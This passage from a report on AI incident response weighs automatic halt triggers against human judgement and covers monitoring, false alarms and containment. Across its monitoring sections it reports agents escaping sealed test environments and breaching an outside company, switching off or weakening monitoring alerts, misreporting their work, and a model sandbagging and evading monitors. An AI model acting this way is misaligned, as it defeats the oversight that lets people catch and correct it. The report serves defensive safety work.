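- Stopping costs $5 million, whether or not the alarm is real.
- Missing a real event costs $500 million, and stopping prevents the whole loss.
- People who use their judgement stop the agents in 80 per cent of real events and in 30 per cent of false alarms.

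If 5 per cent of alarms are real, people stop the agents after 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3 = 32.5 per cent of alarms, at an average cost of about $1.6 million per alarm. They also miss a fifth of the real events, or 1 per cent of all alarms, which adds another $5 million per alarm. The table shows how the comparison changes when fewer alarms are real.

| Share of alarms that are real | Always stopping, per alarm | Judgement: cost of stops | Judgement: cost of missed events | Judgement: total |
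|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 million | $1.6 million | $5.0 million | $6.6 million |
| 3.4% | $5 million | $1.6 million | $3.4 million | $5.0 million |
| 2% | $5 million | $1.6 million | $2.0 million | $3.6 million |

The rule wins at 5 per cent, judgement wins at 2 per cent, and they break even at about 3.4 per cent.

The rule changes the outcome only for alarms that people would let pass. Out of 1,000 alarms at the 5 per cent rate, people would let 10 real events and 665 false alarms pass. Stopping the agents in all 675 cases costs $3,375 million and prevents $5,000 million of damage. At the 2 per cent rate, people would let 4 real events and 686 false alarms pass. Stopping the agents in those 690 cases costs $3,450 million and prevents only $2,000 million of damage.

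In general, let *p* be the share of alarms that are real, *h* the share of real events that people stop, *f* the share of false alarms that they stop, *S* the cost of stopping and *L* the loss from a missed event. The fixed rule is cheaper when

*p*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)] > *S* ÷ *L*.

The left side is the share of real events among the alarms that people would let pass. The right side is the loss a stop causes as a fraction of the loss it prevents, which is 1 per cent here. The left side is about 1.5 per cent at the 5 per cent rate and about 0.6 per cent at the 2 per cent rate.

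Which approach is cheaper therefore depends on how well people judge during a real incident. At the 2 per cent rate, judgement is cheaper only if people stop more than about 65 per cent of real events. If time pressure, incentives and familiarity reduced their success rate from 80 to 60 per cent, judgement would cost about $5.5 million per alarm and the rule would be cheaper. At the 5 per cent rate, where the rule was cheaper, judgement would become slightly cheaper if people stopped 87 per cent of real events.

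The assumption that a stop prevents the whole loss favours the rule. At the 5 per cent rate, the rule is no longer worthwhile if a stop prevents less than about two-thirds of the damage, for example because it usually comes too late. People's mistakes also cluster, which an average success rate doesn't show. A team that wrongly believes a certain warning is harmless will miss every such event, rather than a random fifth of them, until something goes badly wrong.

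No company knows these figures precisely, but a company can estimate them roughly and check whether the choice of rule changes within the plausible range. If one rule is better by a wide margin, rough estimates are enough to choose it.

### Reactor shutdown and Three Mile Island

Nuclear reactors are the best-known example of automatic shutdown. In a common design, the protection system acts when at least two of four independent sensor channels give readings beyond the set limit. It cuts the power to the magnets that hold up the control rods, which then fall into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Operators can shut the reactor down sooner, but nobody has to approve an automatic shutdown. If faulty readings trigger a shutdown by mistake, the plant loses some electricity sales.

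On 28 March 1979, a pump failure at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania caused the pressure in a reactor to rise, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. But a reactor core keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so it still needs cooling. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting the coolant escape.

The emergency pumps also came on automatically. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the operators then cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100, because they thought the system had too much water. Much of the core went without water for long periods and was severely damaged. The commission concluded that the core would have survived if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open. It estimated that the accident would cost $1 billion to $1.86 billion if the owners could repair the plant.

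The operators overrode a good rule while following another one. Their training had conditioned them to keep the water in one tank, the pressurizer, at a specified level, and the level they saw was misleadingly high. A light on the control panel suggested that the relief valve had closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators had no way to separate the important ones from the rest.

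The operators' judgement failed because they had bad information and a trained habit that didn't fit the situation. A fixed rule would have helped if it had also covered when they could turn the pumps off. After the accident, the US regulator told operators to leave the pumps running until set conditions showed that the coolant was safely below boiling point.

An AI company can make the same mistake as the designers of that light if it treats a dashboard that shows "stop command sent" as evidence that an agent has stopped. The company also needs to prevent people from reversing a halt because of one reassuring reading.

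The same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators also interfered with the emergency cooling. The reactor was at only 9 per cent power, and the operators blocked the leak after about 20 minutes, so nothing serious followed. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which built both reactors, wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power could quite possibly damage the fuel. Neither the company nor the regulator told other plants what their operators should do.

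### Stock exchanges and China's four-day rule

US exchanges adopted market-wide trading halts after October 1987, when share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day. The current version halted the market on four days in March 2020, and trading resumed in an orderly way each time. This is weak evidence that the halts help, because nobody can know what would have happened without them.

China introduced a similar rule on 1 January 2016. A 5 per cent fall in its main index of large companies would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent fall would end it for the day. The index hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, when trading ended less than half an hour after the market opened. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

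The regulator blamed what economists call a magnet effect. When the index came close to a limit, investors hurried to sell before a halt could stop them, which pushed the index over the limit. The limits were also too low and too close together. Chinese shares had fallen by 5 per cent in a day several times in the previous year, and after the first halt a further fall of only two percentage points was enough to close the market.

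AI triggers could have a similar effect, because the people subject to a rule know the limit. If a team expects a third anomaly to halt its agents for the weekend, it may rush to finish the job after the second. China's experience is a reason to test a threshold on past records before switching it on, to see how often it would have fired.

### Petrov and the missile alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites detected what appeared to be the launch of a nuclear missile from the United States, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he later said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflected off high clouds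 had apparently set off the alarm.

His decision was clearly right, and it is probably the most famous argument against fixed rules. But it concerned a retaliatory strike, which should never be automatic. A strike would not have prevented the attack, and a mistaken one would have started a nuclear war. In the calculation, *S* was at least as large as *L*, so the condition for a fixed rule could never hold.

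Petrov would have reached the same answer under a different fixed rule, one that barred anyone from treating an attack as real until a second, independent kind of sensor detected it. Requiring two of four channels to agree before a reactor shuts down has a similar purpose. His story is therefore evidence against automatic retaliation and against relying on a single kind of sensor, but not against automatic caution.

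### Does the action have to be safe and reversible?

These cases suggest that a fixed rule works best when a mistaken halt does little harm and people can soon reverse it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* similarly describes circuit-breakers as automatic measures designed to be reset quickly. It considers them generally unsuitable for drastic steps such as shutting down critical infrastructure, because a false alarm would do too much damage. It allows a possible exception, with an extreme threshold, if people can no longer carry out containment themselves.

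The action doesn't have to be reversible, since the formula only compares costs. A mistaken stop that permanently destroys $10,000 of work is easier to justify than a fully reversible one that loses $10 million in sales. But the cost of a reversible action is usually easier to estimate and limit, so whoever writes the rule in advance is less likely to misjudge it badly.

Whether an action is safe also depends on the system. Stopping a research agent may do no harm, while stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records could leave doctors with two incomplete copies. The operator can often prevent this, for instance by building the software so that it always finishes or undoes the current step before it stops.

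It makes sense to automate the first, reversible step and leave irreversible steps to people. If an agent might be out of control, an automatic rule can pause it and cancel its keys. A person should decide whether to delete the model's weights or wipe a server that holds evidence. Once paused, the agent should stay stopped until someone decides to restart it. Otherwise, people who wanted to avoid a halt could wait for it to expire.

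### False alarms and new kinds of failure

A rule that forces a halt on every alarm will usually be wrong. Even at the 5 per cent rate, where always stopping is the better policy, 19 out of 20 halts are unnecessary. The chance that the first 20 halts are all false is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. After such a run, staff may well conclude that the trigger is broken and disable it, just as NASA and its contractor came to accept the damaged seals.

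Making the halt cheaper is often the best response. At the 2 per cent rate, always stopping becomes the better policy once a stop costs less than about $2.9 million. A company that can pause only the affected agents, instead of its whole service, may easily get the cost below that. It can also improve the alarm so that a larger share of alerts are real events. If neither is possible and always stopping is still a much worse policy by this calculation, the decision should go back to people.

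Fixed rules also cover only the situations their writers foresaw. Before Three Mile Island, the US regulator had concentrated on large breaks in the cooling system, although a 1974 government-commissioned study had shown that small breaks were much more likely and could have the same consequences.

The rules set only a minimum, so people can still act when no trigger fires. Basing triggers on effects instead of causes also helps them catch unforeseen failures. The automatic shutdown and the emergency pumps at Three Mile Island responded to pressure readings, so they worked even though nobody had planned for that sequence of failures. Similarly, a trigger for an agent that doesn't stop on command works even if nobody has imagined the cause. People may still take the absence of active triggers as proof that all is well.

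### Staff who would rather not know

People will be reluctant to make a finding that leads to an expensive halt. The best evidence of this in AI comes from Anthropic. Its safety policy until February 2026 required it to slow or pause development if a model crossed certain capability thresholds before the required safeguards were ready. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but as an insider with responsibility for the policy, he isn't a neutral judge of that.

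The pressure was dangerous because the thresholds were open to interpretation. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. When the evidence is that unclear, someone who wants a particular answer can usually find honest-sounding reasons for it.

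A trigger that software checks against a log leaves less room for judgement, since nobody has to report anything or form an opinion. But a team may still be tempted to avoid inconvenient alarms by not logging an agent's network traffic, or by setting the limit slightly above the agent's usual behaviour. Someone outside the team should therefore approve the measurements as well as the rules, and ask why a trigger that used to fire has stopped.

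### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The last objection is that an organisation will rewrite a rule as soon as it becomes too burdensome to follow. The most important test so far is Anthropic's pledge, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place for more capable models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. The thresholds graded models rather than incidents, but like hard triggers, they were conditions fixed in advance that were supposed to force a stop.

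The pledge always had an escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. It had found its thresholds much more ambiguous than expected. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer studies finished only after more powerful models were available. The political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet some of the stronger requirements. Anthropic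 cited a RAND report, which found that the highest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible".

The policy's main argument was that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

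Karnofsky argues that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had thought. If one turns out to be wrong, staff work on meeting its wording instead of reducing risk. He does think the old policy led Anthropic to build stronger defences against jailbreaks than it otherwise would have, because the target was ambitious but achievable. He did not think the later targets could be met without a pause that might last years.

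Critics mostly accept that the old pledge was unworkable, but object that Anthropic had benefited from people believing it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He thinks Anthropic was right to drop it but should still answer for breaking a promise. The blogger thezvi quotes him in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and argues that the reversal will make it harder for companies to coordinate with each other and with governments, because nobody will put much trust in the next commitment.

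Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* reports that Chris Painter of METR welcomed the new emphasis on public risk reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises gradually and no single step seems to justify stopping. Vaughan found a similar pattern at NASA, and fixed thresholds were partly meant to prevent it.

Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company wouldn't keep, and they already doubted that it would pause. They also note that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and that a report that calls the risk unacceptable but still justifies releasing the model would get much less attention.

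Version 3.0 keeps a narrower commitment. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes its lead is significant. A later revision clarified that the company can still pause whenever it thinks it should. This leaves the decision to judgement, which is subject to all the pressures described above.

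The reversal is strong evidence that a company won't keep a fixed rule if its condition is vague, it could stop the business for years, and it gives competitors an advantage. It is weaker evidence against the triggers in this report. Pausing an agent for an hour gives competitors little advantage, and staff can check the logs to see whether the agent used a stolen key. But halting every copy of a popular model would be expensive enough to create the same pressure to abandon the rule, so a company should find out whether its executives would accept such a halt before it adopts that trigger.

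Rules can also weaken in small steps. In October 2024, Anthropic turned a threshold for models that can copy themselves and operate independently into a "checkpoint", which led to more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. In May 2025, the same month it first activated its stronger security standard, it narrowed the range of insiders the standard had to protect against and called this a minor revision. Each change may have been sensible, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a company changed a rule because it learnt something or because the rule was inconvenient.

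Requiring formal approval for changes doesn't stop an organisation from dropping a commitment. Anthropic's policy requires its board to approve changes and the company to publish them, but the company still dropped the pledge. For incident triggers, an organisation can at least ban changes while an incident is open and delay any weakening by, say, thirty days. It could still abandon a rule it no longer believed in, but it couldn't rewrite one during an incident to avoid a halt.

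## Detecting trigger conditions and handling false alarms

A fixed rule works only if someone notices the event it describes. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke out of their sealed environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had no misbehaviour monitors running on those tests, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* reports that Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the activity.

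### The records behind a trigger

Each trigger needs at least one record that shows its condition, and every kind of record has gaps.

| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | An agent used a key nobody gave it, or changed a monitor's settings | Effects on systems the company can't see |
| Network record | Data left the company, or a sealed environment got a reply from outside | Damage inside one machine |
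| Access log for model weights | Who opened the files and how much they copied | Copies taken from a machine already running the model |
| Decoy credential | An agent tried a key it had no reason to touch | An agent that uses only real keys |
| Staff report | Odd behaviour that no rule describes | Anything that looks normal |
| Outside report | Effects on other people's systems | Anything the outsider hasn't noticed |

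Some of these records are more useful in pairs. An approved transfer of weights should appear both in the access log and in the network gateway's count of outgoing data. If the gateway counts 200 gigabytes leaving and the access log has no matching entry, somebody has probably bypassed the log.

A decoy credential is a fake password or key that opens nothing. Staff leave it where a snooping agent might find it, and the access system raises an alarm when anyone tries it. False alarms should be rare because no legitimate task needs the decoy, although a security scan that tests every key it finds would trigger the alarm. An untouched decoy is weak evidence of good behaviour, since a capable agent might recognise it as a fake.

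People notice things that nobody thought to log. OpenAI's reporting framework of September 2026 lets employees flag possible misbehaviour for its safety teams to investigate, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Reports from outsiders also matter, because outsiders can see effects that the company can't and because, as Gomez and colleagues point out, developers have the least incentive to report danger themselves. A company should therefore publish an address for outside reports and make sure someone is reading them at all hours, including at night.

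Investigating an incident requires many facts, even if the trigger needed only one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the information investigators need into three groups. Activity logs record all inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it. System documentation includes the exact model version and a list of recent changes. Tool information covers what each tool let the agent do, how the agent got access, and what state the tool was in before and after.

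Suppose an AI purchasing agent orders 500 chairs instead of 50. The activity log shows whether somebody typed the wrong number. The list of changes shows whether an update the day before altered how the agent reads orders. The shop's records show whether the basket already held 450 chairs from an earlier session, which the current session's log might leave out.

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping full logs for a default period, extending it if an investigation needs more time, and keeping them longer for riskier work, such as agents that can make purchases. They cite Anthropic's 30-day default for customers' data as an example of current practice. A company that deleted its own test logs on that schedule would have had no logs left to examine when the false homicide tip came to light after about ten weeks. But full logs also contain private information, and some approved customers have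 agreements under which the developer normally keeps nothing, which may make a thorough investigation impossible.

### What OpenAI's monitor found

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. Another language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the whole record of a session, including the agent's written reasoning, and assigns a category and a severity level within 30 minutes of the session's end. People review the suspicious cases.

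IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that in its first five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from staff deliberately provoking the agents. No real session triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal of its own.

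In *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, an article written with help from an AI assistant, Shapiro describes the types of behaviour behind these levels. OpenAI labels three as common, meaning each occurs in under 1 per cent of traffic: getting round restrictions, misreporting what the agent did, and hiding doubts about the result. It rates unauthorised data transfers and destructive actions, such as deleting cloud storage, as rare but highly severe.

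Some incidents could have reached S3 or S4 on this report's scale even though there were no top-level alerts. OpenAI's top level depends mostly on what the agent was trying to do, whereas S0 to S4 depend on effects and control. An agent that permanently deletes a customer's data because it misunderstood its task isn't scheming, but the loss could still be an S3.

The absence of top-level alerts also doesn't show that no scheming occurred. OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor misses in real use. Suppose the expected number of top-level events over the five months is λ, and the monitor catches a share *h* of them. If the events are independent, the chance of seeing no alerts is e^(−λ*h*), which falls to 5 per cent when λ*h* is about 3. Seeing no alerts therefore makes an expected number above 3.3 unlikely if the monitor catches 90 per cent of such events,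 but is compatible with an expected number of 30 if it catches only 10 per cent.

The monitor flagged every case that employees reported separately, which is encouraging, but employees tend to report what is easy to notice. Less than 0.1 per cent of traffic was outside its coverage, mainly in custom or local setups. However, 0.1 per cent of 20 million sessions would be 20,000, and unusual setups may well carry unusual risks. The figures also cover only coding work inside OpenAI, not tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach.

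### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when the events it is meant to detect are rare. Suppose agents run 10 million sessions, of which 10 are dangerous. The monitor catches 90 per cent of the dangerous sessions and raises a false alarm in only 0.01 per cent of the harmless ones. It gives 9 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real.

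| Dangerous sessions caught | False alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0.01% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.001% | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |

Cutting the false alarm rate by 90% raises the share of alarms that are real about ninefold, while catching every dangerous session barely changes that share. The invented total happens to be close to OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts, but the similarity is not evidence of how many of those alerts were false.

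If the 10 million sessions take place over five months, the company gets about seven alarms a day. Halting every agent at every alarm would close the business. At the previous section's invented costs, a halt isn't worthwhile when fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is real. But ignoring the alarms would mean ignoring the nine dangerous sessions too.

### A narrow stop, then a broad one

The scope of containment should match the strength of the evidence. On the first alarm, software automatically pauses only the agent involved and suspends its keys. A second check is then run on a different record, such as the network log. If that check also indicates a problem, every copy of the agent that might be involved is stopped.

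Suppose the second check confirms 90 per cent of the real alarms and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the false ones. About 8 of the 9 real alarms and 10 of the 1,000 false ones then lead to a broad stop. The company now has about 18 broad stops in five months instead of 1,009, and nearly half of them are justified. However, about one real alarm in ten fails the second check. When that happens, the agent that caused the alarm is still paused, but its copies keep running until a person looks at the case.

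This works only if the two signals are independent. If the second check were a similar model reading the same transcript and repeated half of the first monitor's mistakes, there would be 500 false broad stops, and fewer than 2 per cent of all broad stops would be justified.

If the second check can't run, for example because the network log is missing, the company should count the result as positive. Otherwise an agent could avoid a broad stop by damaging the log. But if the check randomly fails to run 1 per cent of the time, this rule adds about ten broad stops, so the log has to be reliable.

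A two-stage response suits monitors that score behaviour, because their alarms reflect uncertain judgements more than established facts. But most of the S4 triggers listed earlier call for a broad stop on the first signal. Events such as weights leaving the company or an agent failing to confirm a stop should be rare, and waiting for a second signal could be disastrous. If one of these triggers starts firing every week, it probably needs a second signal as well.

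OpenAI adopted a similar design after the Hugging Face breach. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the four layers, which OpenAI made public on 29 October 2026. The first uses detectors that need little compute to check the model's internal activity for worrying patterns, and they are allowed some false alarms. The second is a language model that reviews the agent's recent reasoning and actions, and the third is an investigating agent that reconstructs the case. For sensitive work, a fourth layer compares the transcript with network logs and other outside evidence before alerting a person. Some critical alerts automatically pause the affected workload.

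OpenAI also sends the second layer a random 5 per cent of the activity that the first layer passes as harmless. If the first layer missed 1,000 bad sessions, about 50 would reach the second layer this way, enough to reveal a problem. If it missed only one, the sample would probably miss it too. Random checks can therefore measure a monitor's common failures but provide little information about its rarest ones.

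When OpenAI replayed the July incident through the new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent check of this result. The replay was also an easy test, because OpenAI had strengthened the system after studying that incident.

In September, an agent in a training run reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be sealed. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person responded three minutes later, but the automatic stop failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*.

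### When the agent's reasoning is harder to read

Much of this monitoring relies on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses "monitorability" to mean how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its plan to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out.

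OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a warning that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and sometimes got through sabotage tasks unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which calls the change "a substantial decrease".

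These results mostly show what Astra can do when someone tells it to hide, and OpenAI found no sign of secret messages in its reasoning. OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. A model that is harder to monitor would also receive fewer flags, so the flags alone can't show that Astra behaves better. OpenAI's other tests of behaviour had similar results, which makes a real improvement more likely.

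A company might not notice its monitor getting worse. If the share of dangerous sessions caught in the earlier example fell from 90 to 45 per cent, the number of alarms would drop only from about 1,009 to about 1,004 or 1,005. The only way to find out is to stage misbehaviour and count how much the monitor catches. OpenAI's first monitor got a perfect score on a staged sabotage test, but OpenAI acknowledged that the test was easier than real use. The company needs to repeat such tests with each new model.

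Training can make the problem worse if developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning reveals misconduct, because the model may learn to hide the reasoning and continue the misconduct. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI therefore leaves a model's training reward unchanged when a monitor flags it. This is a sensible precaution, although it means training may still reward some of the bad behaviour.

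This problem affects hard triggers less than monitors that score behaviour, because none of the nine triggers listed earlier depends on what the agent writes in its reasoning. But agents can still interfere with the alerts. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had weakened and switched off monitoring alerts during two coding tasks, according to Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*.

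### Tens of thousands of cases

Citing unnamed sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September 2026. In these incidents, models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping test environments and trying to get past monitors.

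The number is alarming but is a poor measure of severity. It combines successful and failed attempts, and most of the cases had caused no known harm. Some came from tests in which staff were trying to make the models misbehave. If staff told a model to break a rule, it was following an instruction, which the US agencies' definition doesn't count as a control incident. The companies also do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour gives a large total. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5 per cent of runs in an experiment where it couldn't complete the task any other way.

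Someone still has to review every case. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company was working through "petabytes of agent activity logs" and admitted that the review was slower than he would have liked. If 30,000 cases take 20 minutes each, the review takes 10,000 hours, or about a month of work for sixty people, and they might not reach the worst case until the end.

A company with such a backlog should first run its hard triggers over the old logs, which software can do in hours, and send every match to a person. It can then group the remaining cases by apparent cause and have people read a few from each group. Reading the cases in order of arrival would be fairer to the people who reported them but would delay review of serious incidents behind trivial ones.

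### Harms that no single event reveals

Grouping also reveals harms too small to matter one at a time. Gomez and colleagues distinguish three kinds of shared cause: technical, capability and contextual. Suppose thirty agents misuse passwords in a month. They may all have the same faulty permission, which is a technical cause. A new model may be better at finding passwords, which is a capability cause. Or all thirty may have had tasks they couldn't finish within the rules, which is a contextual cause. Each cause needs a different fix, and thirty separate S2 reports might never lead anyone to look for it.

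The framework sets different time windows for the three kinds, since a software fault may appear within days while a pattern of use can take months to emerge. A window that is too short splits one problem into several small ones, and one that is too long groups unrelated events.

One company's records may not be enough. If the same weakness affects models from two developers, each sees only its own cases unless they share data. Some patterns don't appear in any developer's logs. Gomez and colleagues cite a group of Russian influence campaigns that used AI to mass-produce fake news. Intelligence analysts, journalists and media auditors uncovered the connection.

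Clustering still requires separate events to group. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for harms that continue at a low level across a large population, with no clear start or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these risk factors. A trigger that fired whenever such harm was present would fire every week, and people would soon ignore it, but one that required a single sufficiently severe event might never fire.

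One proposed trigger is a tolerance limit, which fires when the rate, severity or distribution of a harm changes abnormally. Banks already do this with fraud. Some fraud happens every day, and a bank escalates when its losses exceed a preset limit. AI developers also track some rates of this kind. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking how often monitors flag a model during training, which helps staff spot new problems and decide whether to continue.

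Suppose a companion chatbot normally gets 100 complaints a week about emotional dependence. If the complaints are independent, the weekly number typically varies by about 10 (the square root of 100). A trigger that fires above 130 complaints, three times that variation above the average, would fire by chance only about once in ten years. If the true rate doubled to 200, it would almost certainly fire in the first week.

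This is harder for a small service. With an average of 4 complaints a week, the same method gives a limit of 10. If the rate doubled to 8, complaints would exceed 10 in only about 18 per cent of weeks, so the trigger would take more than five weeks on average to fire. Gomez and colleagues warn that there are still too few recorded AI incidents for reliable baselines, and that developers would probably have to pool their data. They would first need common definitions, since OpenAI counts risk factors for mental illness while Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential", and the two only partly overlap.

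A trigger based on sudden change can also miss a gradual increase. If complaints grow by 2 per cent a week and the company compares each week with the previous month, the increase always looks small, yet complaints nearly triple in a year. A company should therefore also set a fixed ceiling. It should check whether the starting level was acceptable too, because a trigger based only on change would never fire if the number of people at risk stayed at 500,000.

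## Containment, the authority to order it, and restart

Once a trigger has fired or a grader has set a level, someone has to decide how much to stop. Pausing one agent may leave thirty other copies doing the same thing, but halting every copy may shut down a hospital's booking system unrelated to the incident. The table lists six containment measures from narrow to broad, with the severity level at which a responder would normally use each.

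| Measure | What it stops | What it costs | What it leaves running | Usual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a permission | One kind of action | The tasks that need it | The agent, with all its other access | S1 |
| Cut network access | Contact with outside systems | Any work that needs the network | The agent itself, which can still do damage locally | S2 |
| Stop a workload | All the agents on one job | That job | Other jobs that use the same model | S2 or S3 |
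| Withdraw the model from some users | Use by certain customers or for certain tasks | Revenue, and the work of innocent customers | Everyone else's access, and the developer's own use | S3 |
| Halt all copies | Every copy the operator controls | Every service built on the model | Copies outside the operator's control | S4 |
| Suspend training | Changes to the model, and whatever agents do during training | Idle hardware and delay | Finished models already in use | S4, or S3 if the incident began in training |

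Even removing a permission, the narrowest measure, can take effect late, because the agent may still hold a temporary key that works until it expires. If the key works for another hour, an agent that acts every two seconds can use it 1,800 more times. TechRadar recommends giving each agent its own short-lived credential that staff can revoke, which also lets them cut off one agent without disturbing the others.

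Cutting the network is usually the quickest way to protect outsiders, but it may also cut off the people trying to stop the agent. The Japanese AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) includes among its controls a separate control interface with higher privileges that keeps working during an anomaly.

A stopped workload may also restart automatically. Many companies use scheduling software that restarts crashed workloads, and it may treat a deliberate stop as a crash unless someone turns automatic restarts off.

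Halting all copies and suspending training are separate decisions. Developers train agents partly by letting them attempt tasks with working tools, so a training run can cause an incident even if nobody outside the company uses the model. Further training may also strengthen the behaviour that caused the incident. If a run uses 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a two-week suspension wastes about $13 million and delays the model. The developer can resume from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, so it doesn't lose the work already done.

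### Corrections after release

The idea of restricting a released model step by step goes back at least to 2023, when O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Deployment Corrections*. Their options for a developer whose model turned out to be dangerous after release included blocking particular users, limiting how often people could use the model, switching off a feature, forbidding certain uses and shutting the model down. They also advised developers to agree these measures with customers beforehand.

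By early 2023, companies were already containing AI incidents by restricting their products or taking them offline. In February, Microsoft limited conversations with its new Bing chatbot to five exchanges because long ones had produced bizarre and hostile replies. It began loosening the limit within days. In March, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because a bug was showing some users the titles of other people's conversations. It restored the chatbot first and the conversation history later.

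Restoring an older version can be slow. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter users excessively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That delay is tolerable for flattery but far too long for an S4 incident, so a company that relies on restoring an older version also needs a faster way to stop the current one.

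The 2023 framework works only while the developer controls access, so it can't help with a model whose weights anyone can download, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged. Restricting customers also doesn't stop an agent that the developer is running itself, and the Hugging Face breach began with such an agent.

### Circuit breakers and step-by-step escalation

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, covers much larger emergencies. He counts an event as a loss of control only if AI systems are operating outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. If regaining control is impossible, a response plan is useless, and the only protection is having made society harder to take over beforehand.

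He treats accidental and adversarial cases differently. If trading agents react to each other's orders faster than people can follow, separating them with a circuit breaker stops the problem, and people can soon reconnect them. An adversarial system adapts to what the responders do, so he recommends increasingly severe measures, each kept in place until people have verified that the threat is gone.

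The measures come in three classes, according to how much infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class | Scale of the disruption | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: authorised steps |
|---|---|---|---|
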